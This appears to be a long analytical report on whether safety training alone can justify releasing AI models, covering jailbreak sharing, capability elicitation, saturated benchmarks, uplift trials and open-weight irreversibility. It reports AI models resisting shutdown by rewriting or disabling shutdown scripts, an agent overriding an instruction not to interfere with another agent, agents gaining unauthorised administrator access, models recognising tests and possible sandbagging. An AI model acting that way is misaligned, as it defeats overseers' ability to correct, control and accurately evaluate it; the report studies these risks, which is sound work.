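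Their method suits slow projects best. They acknowledge that this kind of case is hard to make when a few answers are enough to do serious damage, or when the harm would come before the developer could respond.

### Whether small obstacles deter people

Research on suicide prevention suggests that a small obstacle can stop some people even when they could switch to another tool. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988), by the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew, examines what happened when Britain's gas suppliers gradually removed carbon monoxide from household gas. Gas had accounted for more than 40 percent of suicides in England and Wales in 1963. By 1975 suicides by gas had almost disappeared, and total suicides had fallen from 5,714 a year to 3,693. Other methods remained available, but many people evidently didn't turn to them.

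The comparison fits casual misuse fairly well. A teenager who is angry with a classmate may calm down before finding a model that will write abusive messages. Like the gas suppliers' change, a refusal removes the easiest option when the person wants it.

Refusals should deter impulsive and one-off misuse more than large-scale professional crime, even when neither person has any technical skill. A suicidal crisis often passes, but the prospect of easy money is still there the next day. A professional can also use the same jailbreak many times. An hour's search for one is a lot of work for a single bullying message, but spread over 1,000 fraudulent messages it comes to 3.6 seconds each.

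### When one person's jailbreak serves everyone

These differences in patience and skill matter less if the people who find jailbreaks share them. A casual misuser then only needs to find instructions from someone who has defeated the training. In the example above, a shared universal jailbreak that the developer failed to block would cut the delay from 60 days to almost none and raise the harm back to $55 million. The 10-minute result in the institute's tests came from an expert using a weakness that was already public.

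When people share jailbreaks, *b* can depend on the best jailbreak in circulation rather than on the user's skill. If *b* is low in tests with unskilled users, it may therefore rise once skilled users have had time to work on the model. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method of producing universal jailbreaks for even the best-defended systems, so the supply of jailbreaks may not depend on how many experts look for them.

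The developer of a hosted model can read public jailbreak instructions too. Clymer and colleagues have their testers search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks throughout the model's life. The developer's daily updates also cover the jailbreaks they find, and the developer buys a jailbreak whenever its price falls to what a novice might pay. Widely shared jailbreaks should then stop working fairly soon, as long as the developer keeps looking.

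Finding and fixing jailbreaks helps most against casual misusers, whom refusals already deter best. They rely on jailbreaks that are easy to find, which are also the easiest for a developer to find and fix. A well-funded group can pay more for a jailbreak than the developer's bounty or discover one itself, and it has a strong reason to keep the method secret so that it keeps working.

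## Whether a developer can know what a model can do

Refusals won't stop a well-funded group that has found its own jailbreak, so a developer who relies on safety training alone has to be confident that such a group would gain very little from the model. That confidence comes mostly from tests, but a model can, for several reasons, seem less capable in a test than it is when someone else uses it.

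### Getting the most out of a model

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out its best performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, cites the testing organisation Apollo Research's observation that models that fail when given a bare question and no tools often succeed with a better set-up. A score can greatly understate what a model can do, as it did for gpt-oss before OpenAI trained away its refusals.

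Testing people and a model together may also understate what the model can do, because people may get too little out of it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Yet the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help.

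Developers know about this problem, but not all of them promise to deal with it. In March 2025, 7 of the 12 published company policies included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, quotes one that tells testers to allow for the resources of the attackers they have in mind. The review gave that policy 75 percent on this point and noted that it didn't specify those resources or how much computing power the testers would use for fine-tuning.

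Even a developer that tries hard to elicit a model's abilities may not know whether it has done enough. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) said it was not highly confident in its elicitation of the model's ability to deceive and sabotage.

### What people add after release

Testers can only use the tools that exist when they run the test. In a post on the lessons of a large biology trial, METR (2026) points out that outside developers may need months to build software that makes a new model more useful.

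Nobody has a general figure for how much such additions matter. OpenAI's extra hacking training made little difference to gpt-oss, but someone with a better method might get a different result.

### Tests that no longer tell models apart

Until recently, a developer could often point to a biology test on which its model did worse than experts. METR notes that models now beat experts on most such tests, and that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

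A test is saturated when nearly every new model gets top marks, and it then can't show whether one model is more dangerous than another. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks had stopped being informative. Recent models had improved mainly on the difficult tasks, which researchers expect to matter most for real risks. An average over all the tasks would hide much of that improvement.

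A developer whose tests are saturated has to rely on weaker evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant tests were saturated, so Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

Short tests can also mislead. Most biology benchmarks grade one answer to one question, but someone misusing a model could spend days asking follow-up questions and comparing answers from several models.

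These tests can also exaggerate what a model can do. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that benchmarks built from the charts and images chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary lab work. A model may also have seen the answers in training. OpenAI worried about this when its Astra model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, so it built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. A model that saturates a test isn't necessarily dangerous, but its developer can no longer point to a low score, which is the easiest way to show that a model isn't dangerous.

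### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently because it can tell that someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can do this. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked each model which was which.

The result is an AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen record from a test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record from real use, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did better than its predecessors.

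Elicitation matters even for this ability. Using one set of questions for every model, instead of the questions that worked best for each, lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08.

Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, not how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or whether they then act differently. The evidence on behaviour is more limited. According to the financial site Upstox, Anthropic found a "moderate effect" in Claude Opus 4.6, which generally followed safety expectations more closely once it suspected a test. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports "concerning hints" of the same awareness but only modest effects on behaviour.

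If a model refuses more often when it recognises a test, anyone who relies on refusals may overestimate how reliably it refuses in use. This is less of a problem for the argument that safety training is enough because the model's capability is low, since that argument doesn't depend on refusals. To undermine it, a model would have to recognise the test and then do badly at something it can do.

### Models that hold back

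Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. The standard remedy is to train the model on the dangerous task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and see whether it improves. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes how this could fail. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so if the model never makes a good attempt, there is nothing to reward. A model that recognised the procedure might hold back to avoid extra safeguards or being kept from release. The paper studies this possibility in a simulation of OpenAI's biology set-up.

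Nobody knows how much released models hold back on purpose. Commenting on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, thezvi agrees with the company that conscious sandbagging would probably be discovered over time. He is less sure that a model that doesn't put in much effort would be discovered. He thinks such low effort clearly happens to some extent, though not yet enough to be a serious problem.

Anthropic argues in a report that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as reasoning that doesn't show in what they write. thezvi objects that the evidence comes from evaluations, and a model with such capabilities might recognise that it is being evaluated. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert capabilities were false. Together, its claims implied a very low risk from misaligned models, but the company rated the risk as low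 rather than very low to allow for its uncertainty.

### Measuring uplift directly

A developer can avoid some of these problems by testing people instead of models. The developer gives one group a model and another only the internet, and the difference between their success rates estimates *u*, the uplift in the harm formula. RAND and OpenAI ran early trials of this kind in 2024, using written plans and answers, on models that are now long out of date.

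Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial in a physical laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models of mid-2025, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

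| Outcome | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

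Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that models made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without a model, that interval means that about 4.6 to 15.5 percent could succeed with one, a change of between minus 2 and plus 9 percentage points.

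That doesn't show that the models were dangerous, since the interval includes the possibility that they had no effect or even hindered the participants. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

But the trial doesn't show that the models were safe either. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent. At the rates they got, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to ask about. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. When the possible harm is a catastrophe, even an uplift far too small for this trial to detect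 could matter.

### A second look at the same trial

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) studied the participants' notebooks and chat records and found a problem other than a lack of hands-on skill. Another reading of the result is that hands-on skill is the obstacle and no chatbot can supply it. That would strongly support the argument from low capability, because nobody could skip that step.

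Part of the DNA task was choosing the right fragments from a list of 17, which only requires reading sequences. Of the 77 people with models, 60 asked for materials, and the original coding counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had asked for several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right fragments in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method. Twelve of the 29 made the right product, so the success rate at the bench was as high as 41 percent. Dividing by the original 56 gives 21 percent, which makes a lack of laboratory skill look like a bigger cause of failure than it was.

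Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the 29 may have been the more able participants, so the others might have failed at the lab work anyway. But mid-2025 models often gave bad advice, and the team reports that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so some of what looked like a lasting human limitation was a fault in the earlier models. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

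In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. The newer human trials test planning rather than laboratory work. Anthropic ran one in 2026 in which 33 PhD-level biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario. Those with models averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, but no plan was fully viable.

Even a clear laboratory result wouldn't translate directly into risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a twofold increase in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people.

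### Acting before the evidence is in

Developers have sometimes responded to this doubt by adding protection before they knew it was needed. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold that required them, though it hadn't established this. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own small trials contributed to the decision by showing notable uplift in planning to acquire a biological weapon. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology on similar grounds, without definite evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

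OpenAI did the same with Astra in August 2026, saying after preliminary tests that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, OpenAI had designated Astra its first Critical model, saying that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

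OpenAI first launched a model that it treated as High for cyberattacks in February 2026, so the step from High to Critical took about seven months. Hong and colleagues began their trial in late June 2025 and published it in mid-February 2026, nearly eight months later. Cyber tests run much faster than laboratory trials, and the pace of progress in the two fields may differ. But by the time a trial that slow is published, developers may well have replaced the models it tested. METR counts four new frontier models released while the participants were still working.

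For this reason, METR urges companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows the safeguards are necessary. Recent classifiers for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, and using them early lets a company learn which legitimate requests they block.

Doubt about what a model can do doesn't always lead to more protection. In 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The old wording covered a model that could "significantly help" threat actors, while the new one requires a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reports that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. A more specific threshold may be easier to test, but this change also put a difficult case below it.

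### When doubt justifies a safeguard

"Cannot rule out" is a poor rule by itself, since no test can rule anything out completely. A developer also has to ask how likely the error is and what it would cost. Suppose that a model's tests put it below a threshold. Let *p* be the chance that it is really above, *L* the loss to expect in that case without further safeguards, and *r* the share of that loss that the safeguards would avert. They are worth adding when

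$$p \times r \times L > C$$

where *C* is their full cost, including the legitimate work they block. With *p* = 5 percent, *r* = 0.5 and *L* = $1 billion, the developer can justify spending up to $25 million, although the model is probably harmless.

The value of *p* depends on how often the tests miss a dangerous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts gave the model a 20 percent chance of being above the threshold before anyone tested it. The tests miss 20 percent of dangerous models and correctly clear 95 percent of harmless ones. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives

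$$p=\frac{0.20\times 0.20}{0.20\times 0.20+0.80\times 0.95}=\frac{0.04}{0.80}=0.05$$

If the testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperformed, the tests might miss 60 percent of dangerous models instead. The table shows how that changes the justified spending for this model and for a much weaker one, with *r* still at 0.5 and *L* at $1 billion.

| Model | Chance of being above the threshold before testing | Justified spending if tests miss 20% | Justified spending if tests miss 60% |
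|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the threshold | 20% | $25 million | $68 million |
| Far below it | 0.1% | $105,000 | $316,000 |

A bad test of the model near the threshold keeps the developer from seeing a reason to spend another $43 million on protection. For the weak model, the error changes the amount worth spending by about $200,000, which may well be less than a monitoring system costs.

The rule depends on *p* and *L*, which are both guesses. It also favours precaution slightly less than it should for hosted models, because a developer can usually remove a safeguard that proves unnecessary, and so may bear its burden for only a few months. Anthropic, for example, loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models in 2026.

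### What defenders can reply

People who defend the argument from low capability accept that tests make errors, and ask for a safety margin wide enough to allow for them. Fast progress in the industry weakens this reply less than it seems to, because a given set of weights doesn't improve by itself. A developer can use OpenAI's seven months from High to Critical to judge how soon its next model may need safeguards. For the model it has already tested, the margin has to cover better elicitation, new tools and further training. That margin is still hard to size, because the effect of extra training differed so much between biology and hacking in the gpt-oss study.

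Another reply is that the developer can test again. METR proposes large trials about twice a year, as a check on the quicker tests that companies run for each model. The Hong trial cost $1.9 million. That is far less than the $25 million in the example but more than many developers can afford, so METR suggests that companies pool their money or that public institutes run the trials. METR limits the proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse, because a later trial is useful only if someone can still tighten the safeguards.

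Experience after release helps in the same way. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) says it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This track record is reasonable evidence, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release.

The best reply is that for some models no plausible error matters. If a model can't follow a simple protocol, better prompts won't give it a virologist's skills, and it probably isn't hiding them. The rule gives the same result as long as *L* stays moderate. With a loss of $1 trillion, which a bad pandemic could exceed, the weak model's figure rises from $105,000 to $105 million. The defender then has to show that the chance is far below 0.1 percent, which is easy to believe for a model like GPT-2.

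The boundary of this group is harder to define. A model that can't pick the right DNA fragments from a short list doesn't necessarily qualify. The models in the Hong trial often led people to the wrong fragments, and they were among the best in the world at the time.

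## What happens when a release cannot be undone

A developer who releases a model protected only by safety training may learn months later that the model is more dangerous than it seemed. If the model is hosted, the developer can still retrain it, put a filter in front of it, limit access to customers whose identity has been checked, or shut it down. These measures can't take back answers that people have already copied, but they can prevent further harmful ones.

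A company that has published a model's weights can delete the files from its own page and ask other sites to do the same, but everyone who downloaded them keeps a working copy. The company's filters run on its own servers, so they don't cover those copies, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals by training the model further. After Stable Diffusion 1.5, a downloadable image generator, was released, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. It was eventually withdrawn, but according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, it still circulates widely.

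After a model's weights are published, its developer can still reduce accidental harm, such as bad advice to a distressed customer, by releasing a safer version. Concordia AI found the August 2026 version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro considerably safer than the April one, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*, and a business that runs the April weights can switch to the new ones. Many people also use open models through hosting companies, which can install an update or add their own filters. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that one such platform, OpenRouter, processed about 33.6 trillion tokens (units of text) with another DeepSeek model in the week after its release. A safer version doesn't prevent deliberate misuse of the old one, because someone who wants the old version's faults has no reason to update.

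### The cost of a wrong judgement

Suppose a newly released model turns out to add $1 million of harm a day (the numbers here are invented). If the developer hosts the model and fixes it within 7 days, the mistake costs $7 million. If the developer has published the weights, the model keeps adding harm until equivalent models are common and misusers no longer need this one. If that takes 120 days, the mistake costs $120 million. Better defences elsewhere may reduce the daily harm, but no one can recall the files to end it sooner.

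Before release, the developer doesn't know whether its judgement is wrong. Let *q* be the chance that it is, *h* the daily harm in that case, *T* the number of days until equivalent models are common and *t* the number of days a hosted model would take to fix. The expected extra cost of publishing the weights instead of hosting the model is

$$q \times h \times (T - t)$$

With *q* = 5 percent, this comes to 0.05 × $1 million × 113, or $5.65 million. A developer who expects the public to gain more than that from downloading the model has a good case for publishing it. If the mistake would add $1 billion of harm a day, the figure rises to $5.65 billion. At $1,000 a day it is only $5,650, which the benefits of almost any useful model would outweigh, so irreversibility is a weak objection to publishing a model whose worst mistakes would do little harm.

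The example holds only if the developer hosting the model notices the problem quickly and is willing to give up revenue by restricting a popular product. Anthropic went about 11 months without its biological-weapons classifiers on contractor chats, and a company that took that long to fix a dangerous public model would lose the whole advantage of hosting.

The example also understates the harm of publishing. On day 121, people still suffer $1 million of harm a day, but that harm no longer depends on this release. Equivalent models also become common only if other developers publish them, either because they made the same mistake or because they decided the damage was already done. If those developers don't publish, the first release keeps adding harm.

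### How long open models take to catch up

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models in 2026 trail the frontier by about four months, which is close to the 120-day figure. The UK AI Security Institute's comparison on cyber tasks put the lag at four to seven months.

Other estimates of the gap are longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about 8 months behind the frontier. According to McGuire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek's own technical paper describes V4's reasoning and its performance as an agent as comparable to closed models released about six months earlier.

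With 30-day months, the invented mistake would cost:

| Estimate of the lag | Length | Added harm at $1 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open models in 2026 | 4 months | $120 million |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | $120 million to $210 million |
| DeepSeek's comparison for V4, as reported by McGuire | about 6 months | $180 million |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | $240 million |

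The estimates cover different models and different tests, so they don't show a trend. An overall estimate of the lag can also be wrong for a particular danger. Open models might be four months behind at programming and a year behind at virology, and a developer worried about pathogens would need the virology figure.

These lags apply most directly to a company that publishes a model as good as the best closed ones. V4 was well short of that, but McGuire thought it was probably the best open model. If V4 had contained an unforeseen danger, it would have added harm until another open developer caught up, and the lag behind closed models doesn't measure how long that would take. A model weaker than the best open one should add much less harm, which is the reasoning behind DeepSeek's lowest tier.

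When open models lag only a short time behind hosted ones, each irreversible mistake does less harm, but defenders also have less time to prepare. If a company finds a dangerous ability in its hosted model today and open models are four months behind, defenders have about four months before anyone can download a model with the same ability, unless open developers decide to withhold it.

### DeepSeek's model with and without its guardrails

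Downloaded weights don't include the hosted product's filters, so a test of the hosted product can be misleading about the downloaded model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is a rare comparison of the two for a widely used model. It covers the version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek released on 13 August.

Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, describes the tests as black-box, meaning the evaluators studied the model's behaviour but not its internals. The tests covered cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

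In the loss-of-control tests, the model rewrote the shutdown script 40 percent of the time without DeepSeek's guardrails and 12 percent of the time with them. If the two sets of tests were otherwise alike, the guardrails prevented 70 percent of the rewrites.

Even the 40 percent rate isn't a worst case, because the model in the unguarded tests still had its safety training, which a downloader could remove. Báo Mới reports a similar warning from Concordia AI that the August version's improvements depend on protections built into the model, which people with enough technical skill could get around.

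Two things make the model's resistance to being shut down less alarming. The evaluators found that it had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its creators, so it could do little to act on that resistance. Faisal also notes that the behaviour appeared in scripted tests, not in live use.

DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment. Concordia AI says that it designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, that the two agreed in advance on a fee that didn't depend on the results, and that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI isn't a complete outsider, because it has a formal cooperation agreement with DeepSeek, according to Báo Mới. But the 40 percent figure was embarrassing for DeepSeek, and its publication is some evidence that the relationship didn't soften the report.

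A separate evaluation by the Beijing safety company Fangcun AI found that a simple instruction can make a model much less likely to interfere with its shutdown. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of a smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017, through DeepSeek's public programming interface and without DeepSeek's funding. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests when Fangcun warned it that a shutdown was imminent, but in only 2 percent when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

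A business that runs a downloaded copy can't use DeepSeek's filters, but it can add such an instruction. However, it has to know that the instruction is needed, and a malicious user would leave it out. Instructions also failed elsewhere in the evaluation. During one long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although the testers had told it not to interfere. The Straits Times adds that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated, so it may behave differently in normal use.

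Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, argues in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that alignment during training can't ensure safety by itself, and that running models also need external monitoring. The developer can monitor a hosted model, but monitoring a downloaded copy depends on whoever runs it, who may be a careful hospital or someone the monitoring is meant to catch.

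### Protections that stay in the weights

Since refusals are easy to remove from published weights, some developers and researchers have tried to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. In the harm formula, publication largely cancels the reduction in *b* from refusal training, but it doesn't reverse the reduction in uplift, *u*, from leaving out the knowledge.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text about dual-use biology, which can serve both research and weapons, from the pretraining data and training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then attacked the models by training them further on text related to biological threats.

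According to the paper, earlier protections added after pretraining had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of such training. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, roughly 2,500 books' worth of text. This was more than ten times the resistance of the existing methods tested. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

This is the best evidence that a training-level measure can survive publication, but it has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was put in the prompt, for instance through a search tool, so a misuser who can find the right papers could have a model explain them. An attacker with more text or computing power could also go beyond what the team tried. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing material from the ordinary biology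 that remains.

The filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI's partial filtering of biology material for gpt-oss seems to have made little difference to the model's test scores. Very thorough filtering harms legitimate users more, because a virologist may need the knowledge that the filter removed. The developer must choose the filter before the most expensive stage of training, so it can't use this method to repair a model it has already published.

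Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly tried something similar for hacking, by releasing advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. The protection depends on how they reduced those abilities. If the models never learned the techniques, someone who downloads a model has to teach it. If the models learned the techniques and were then trained to withhold them, further training can probably restore the abilities quickly. Hacking is also harder to filter out than a list of dangerous pathogens, because much of it is ordinary programming skill used for a bad purpose, and defenders need many of the same techniques.

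An outside test before release can at least show whether such a measure works. Tencent hired two safety companies, Fangcun and Alice, to assess the risks of its Hy4 model before releasing the weights, according to Báo Mới.

### What publication makes possible

People who favour open release want things that a hosted service can't offer, or can offer only while its owner agrees.

DeepSeek gives its reasons for releasing open weights in the risk policy it published in December 2026. As 程 reports them, open weights speed up academic research, drive economic innovation, and let outsiders inspect a model and verify how it behaves. Organisations that run a model locally can keep their data under local control and adapt the model to their own defences. All this reduces dependence on any single point of failure.

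The argument that open weights help research has strong support. Because Google had published Gemma's weights, Karne could compare monitors that read the model's internal activity with monitors that read only text. Lee and colleagues needed GPT-2's weights to show that training had bypassed the model's toxic behaviour without removing it. Much of what critics know about the weakness of safety training comes from open models. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told Global Times that limited access to the internals of closed systems can constrain researchers' work, while open weights allow more outside scrutiny.

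Local control matters most to organisations with sensitive data. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patient records to another company, perhaps in another country. Exame reports that businesses also like being able to combine suppliers and adapt each model to their needs. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's policy is to weigh the risk of misuse against the help that local models give to security defenders and people who build safety tools. A model that can be adapted may be the only useful one for defenders who, like the students in Campbell's study, keep having legitimate requests refused.

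Irreversibility has advantages for these users. A company can raise the price of a hosted model, change its behaviour overnight or withdraw it from a country, but it can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer. A researcher with a copy can also repeat an experiment on the same weights years later, which is impossible with a hosted model once the company has retired it.

But many of these benefits don't require the most capable model. Last year's model may work well for a hospital that wants to summarise patient records privately, and a study of how refusals work can use a small one. Holding back a dangerous model until the risks are better understood would only delay the benefits for such users. The delay would hurt a security team facing attackers with the latest tools more, or a start-up competing with the owner of a closed model.

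### Releasing in stages and by channel

Developers can try to get some of the benefits of both kinds of release by publishing in stages. They might host the model for a while, watch how people use it, and publish the weights only if they find nothing alarming.

In the invented example, suppose that the developer hosts the model for 60 days first. If its judgement was wrong, there is a 70 percent chance that the hosted stage reveals the mistake in time for a repair by day 7. Otherwise the developer publishes the weights and the harm continues until day 120. The expected cost of a mistake, in millions of dollars, is

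$$0.7 \times 7 + 0.3 \times 120 = 40.9$$

Holding the weights back for two months would cost about a third of the $120 million that publishing them immediately would cost, but people who want them would have to wait.

The saving depends on what the developer can learn while hosting the model. If the model runs behind good filters, users will rarely see what it does without them. Users also can't retrain it as a downloader could. If the chance of discovering the mistake is only 20 percent, the expected cost is $97.4 million, and the delay saves much less. The developer can learn more by testing without filters, or by letting trusted researchers try to alter the model, although anyone who receives the weights might leak them.

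DeepSeek's policy allows staged release and requires separate approval for each channel, so approval to host a model doesn't cover publishing its weights. According to Exame, DeepSeek writes that the question is rarely whether to release a model, and more often through which channel and under what conditions.

DeepSeek approves each release channel separately because the available protections differ. According to 程, the company first assesses what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the protections available in that channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A model that can help with cyberattacks may pass as a hosted service, where DeepSeek has filters, but fail as a download.

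The policy also makes the teams that evaluate safety independent of those that manage releases, ChinaTechNews reports. That should make evaluators less likely to base their results on a release deadline. Each model card must summarise the evaluations and give the reasons for the release. Outsiders can then check the reasoning, but if they first see it when the weights are released, they will find any mistake too late to undo the release.

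In December 2025, Transformer criticized DeepSeek for releasing its V3.2 model without any apparent safety testing. It said V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but that a developer needs to know whether a model is that capable before releasing it.

### Stolen weights

A developer can undo the release of a hosted model only while it holds the only copies of the weights. A thief who takes the weights can run them without filters, remove the model's refusals and publish the result. Theft can thus turn a hosted release into an open one, without the benefits an open release would have brought to honest users.

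In the invented example, a 2 percent chance that someone steals and publishes the weights at the start raises the expected cost of a mistake with a hosted model from $7 million to about $9.3 million (0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 120). A 10 percent chance raises it to $18.3 million. Both figures are far below the $120 million for a published model, so the risk of theft doesn't make hosting equivalent to publication.

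A thief may prefer to keep the files secret. Far fewer people would then have the model, but they would probably include a determined adversary, and refusals barely slow down someone like that. The developer might also be unaware of the theft and still believe that its filters and bans cover every user.

Developers have begun to treat the loss of model weights as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. 程 reports that DeepSeek's policy includes protecting its weights from theft or unauthorised release. The same article says that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the first week of December 2026 that they would slow down to strengthen their weight security and alignment work. The danger can also come from inside. In OpenAI's July incident, agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

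How much a developer should spend on preventing theft depends on why it considers the model safe. If the model is weak enough that the developer would willingly publish its weights, theft would do little harm to others. But if the developer's safety case relies on being able to patch or withdraw the model, that case also relies on keeping the weights secure, because the developer can't patch or withdraw a stolen copy.

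## The record of releases from 2019 to 2025

Developers have been releasing language models since 2019, and no release up to the end of 2025 is publicly known to have contributed to a catastrophe. Several of these models had no safety training, and most of the others had further protections, so the record supports relying on training alone only in cases where training is what prevented a catastrophe.

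### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 to refuse anything. When it announced the model in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the larger versions one at a time over nine months while it watched for misuse.

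A few people on the forums OpenAI monitored discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and they discussed it less by mid-May. In November, Solaiman and colleagues reported "minimal evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that the state-sponsored groups most likely to have the means and motive are also the hardest to observe. OpenAI's delay in releasing the model probably didn't prevent much misuse, because a group of students published a similar one before OpenAI had finished its release.

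OpenAI gave selected developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020 through a programming interface, which OpenAI said would make it easier to respond to misuse. As that year's US election approached, academics worried that people would use the model to spread disinformation, VentureBeat reported. GPT-3 had no refusal training. OpenAI relied on a small initial group of users, reviews of what customers planned to build, and limits on how much they could use the model.

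According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company stopped hundreds of attempts to misuse GPT-3. The misuse was much more varied than the disinformation OpenAI had prepared for, and included promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. The company discovered these uses only because it was monitoring users. It had capped the length of the model's answers to make long misleading articles harder to produce, but a pilot study found that such caps had little effect on policy violations.

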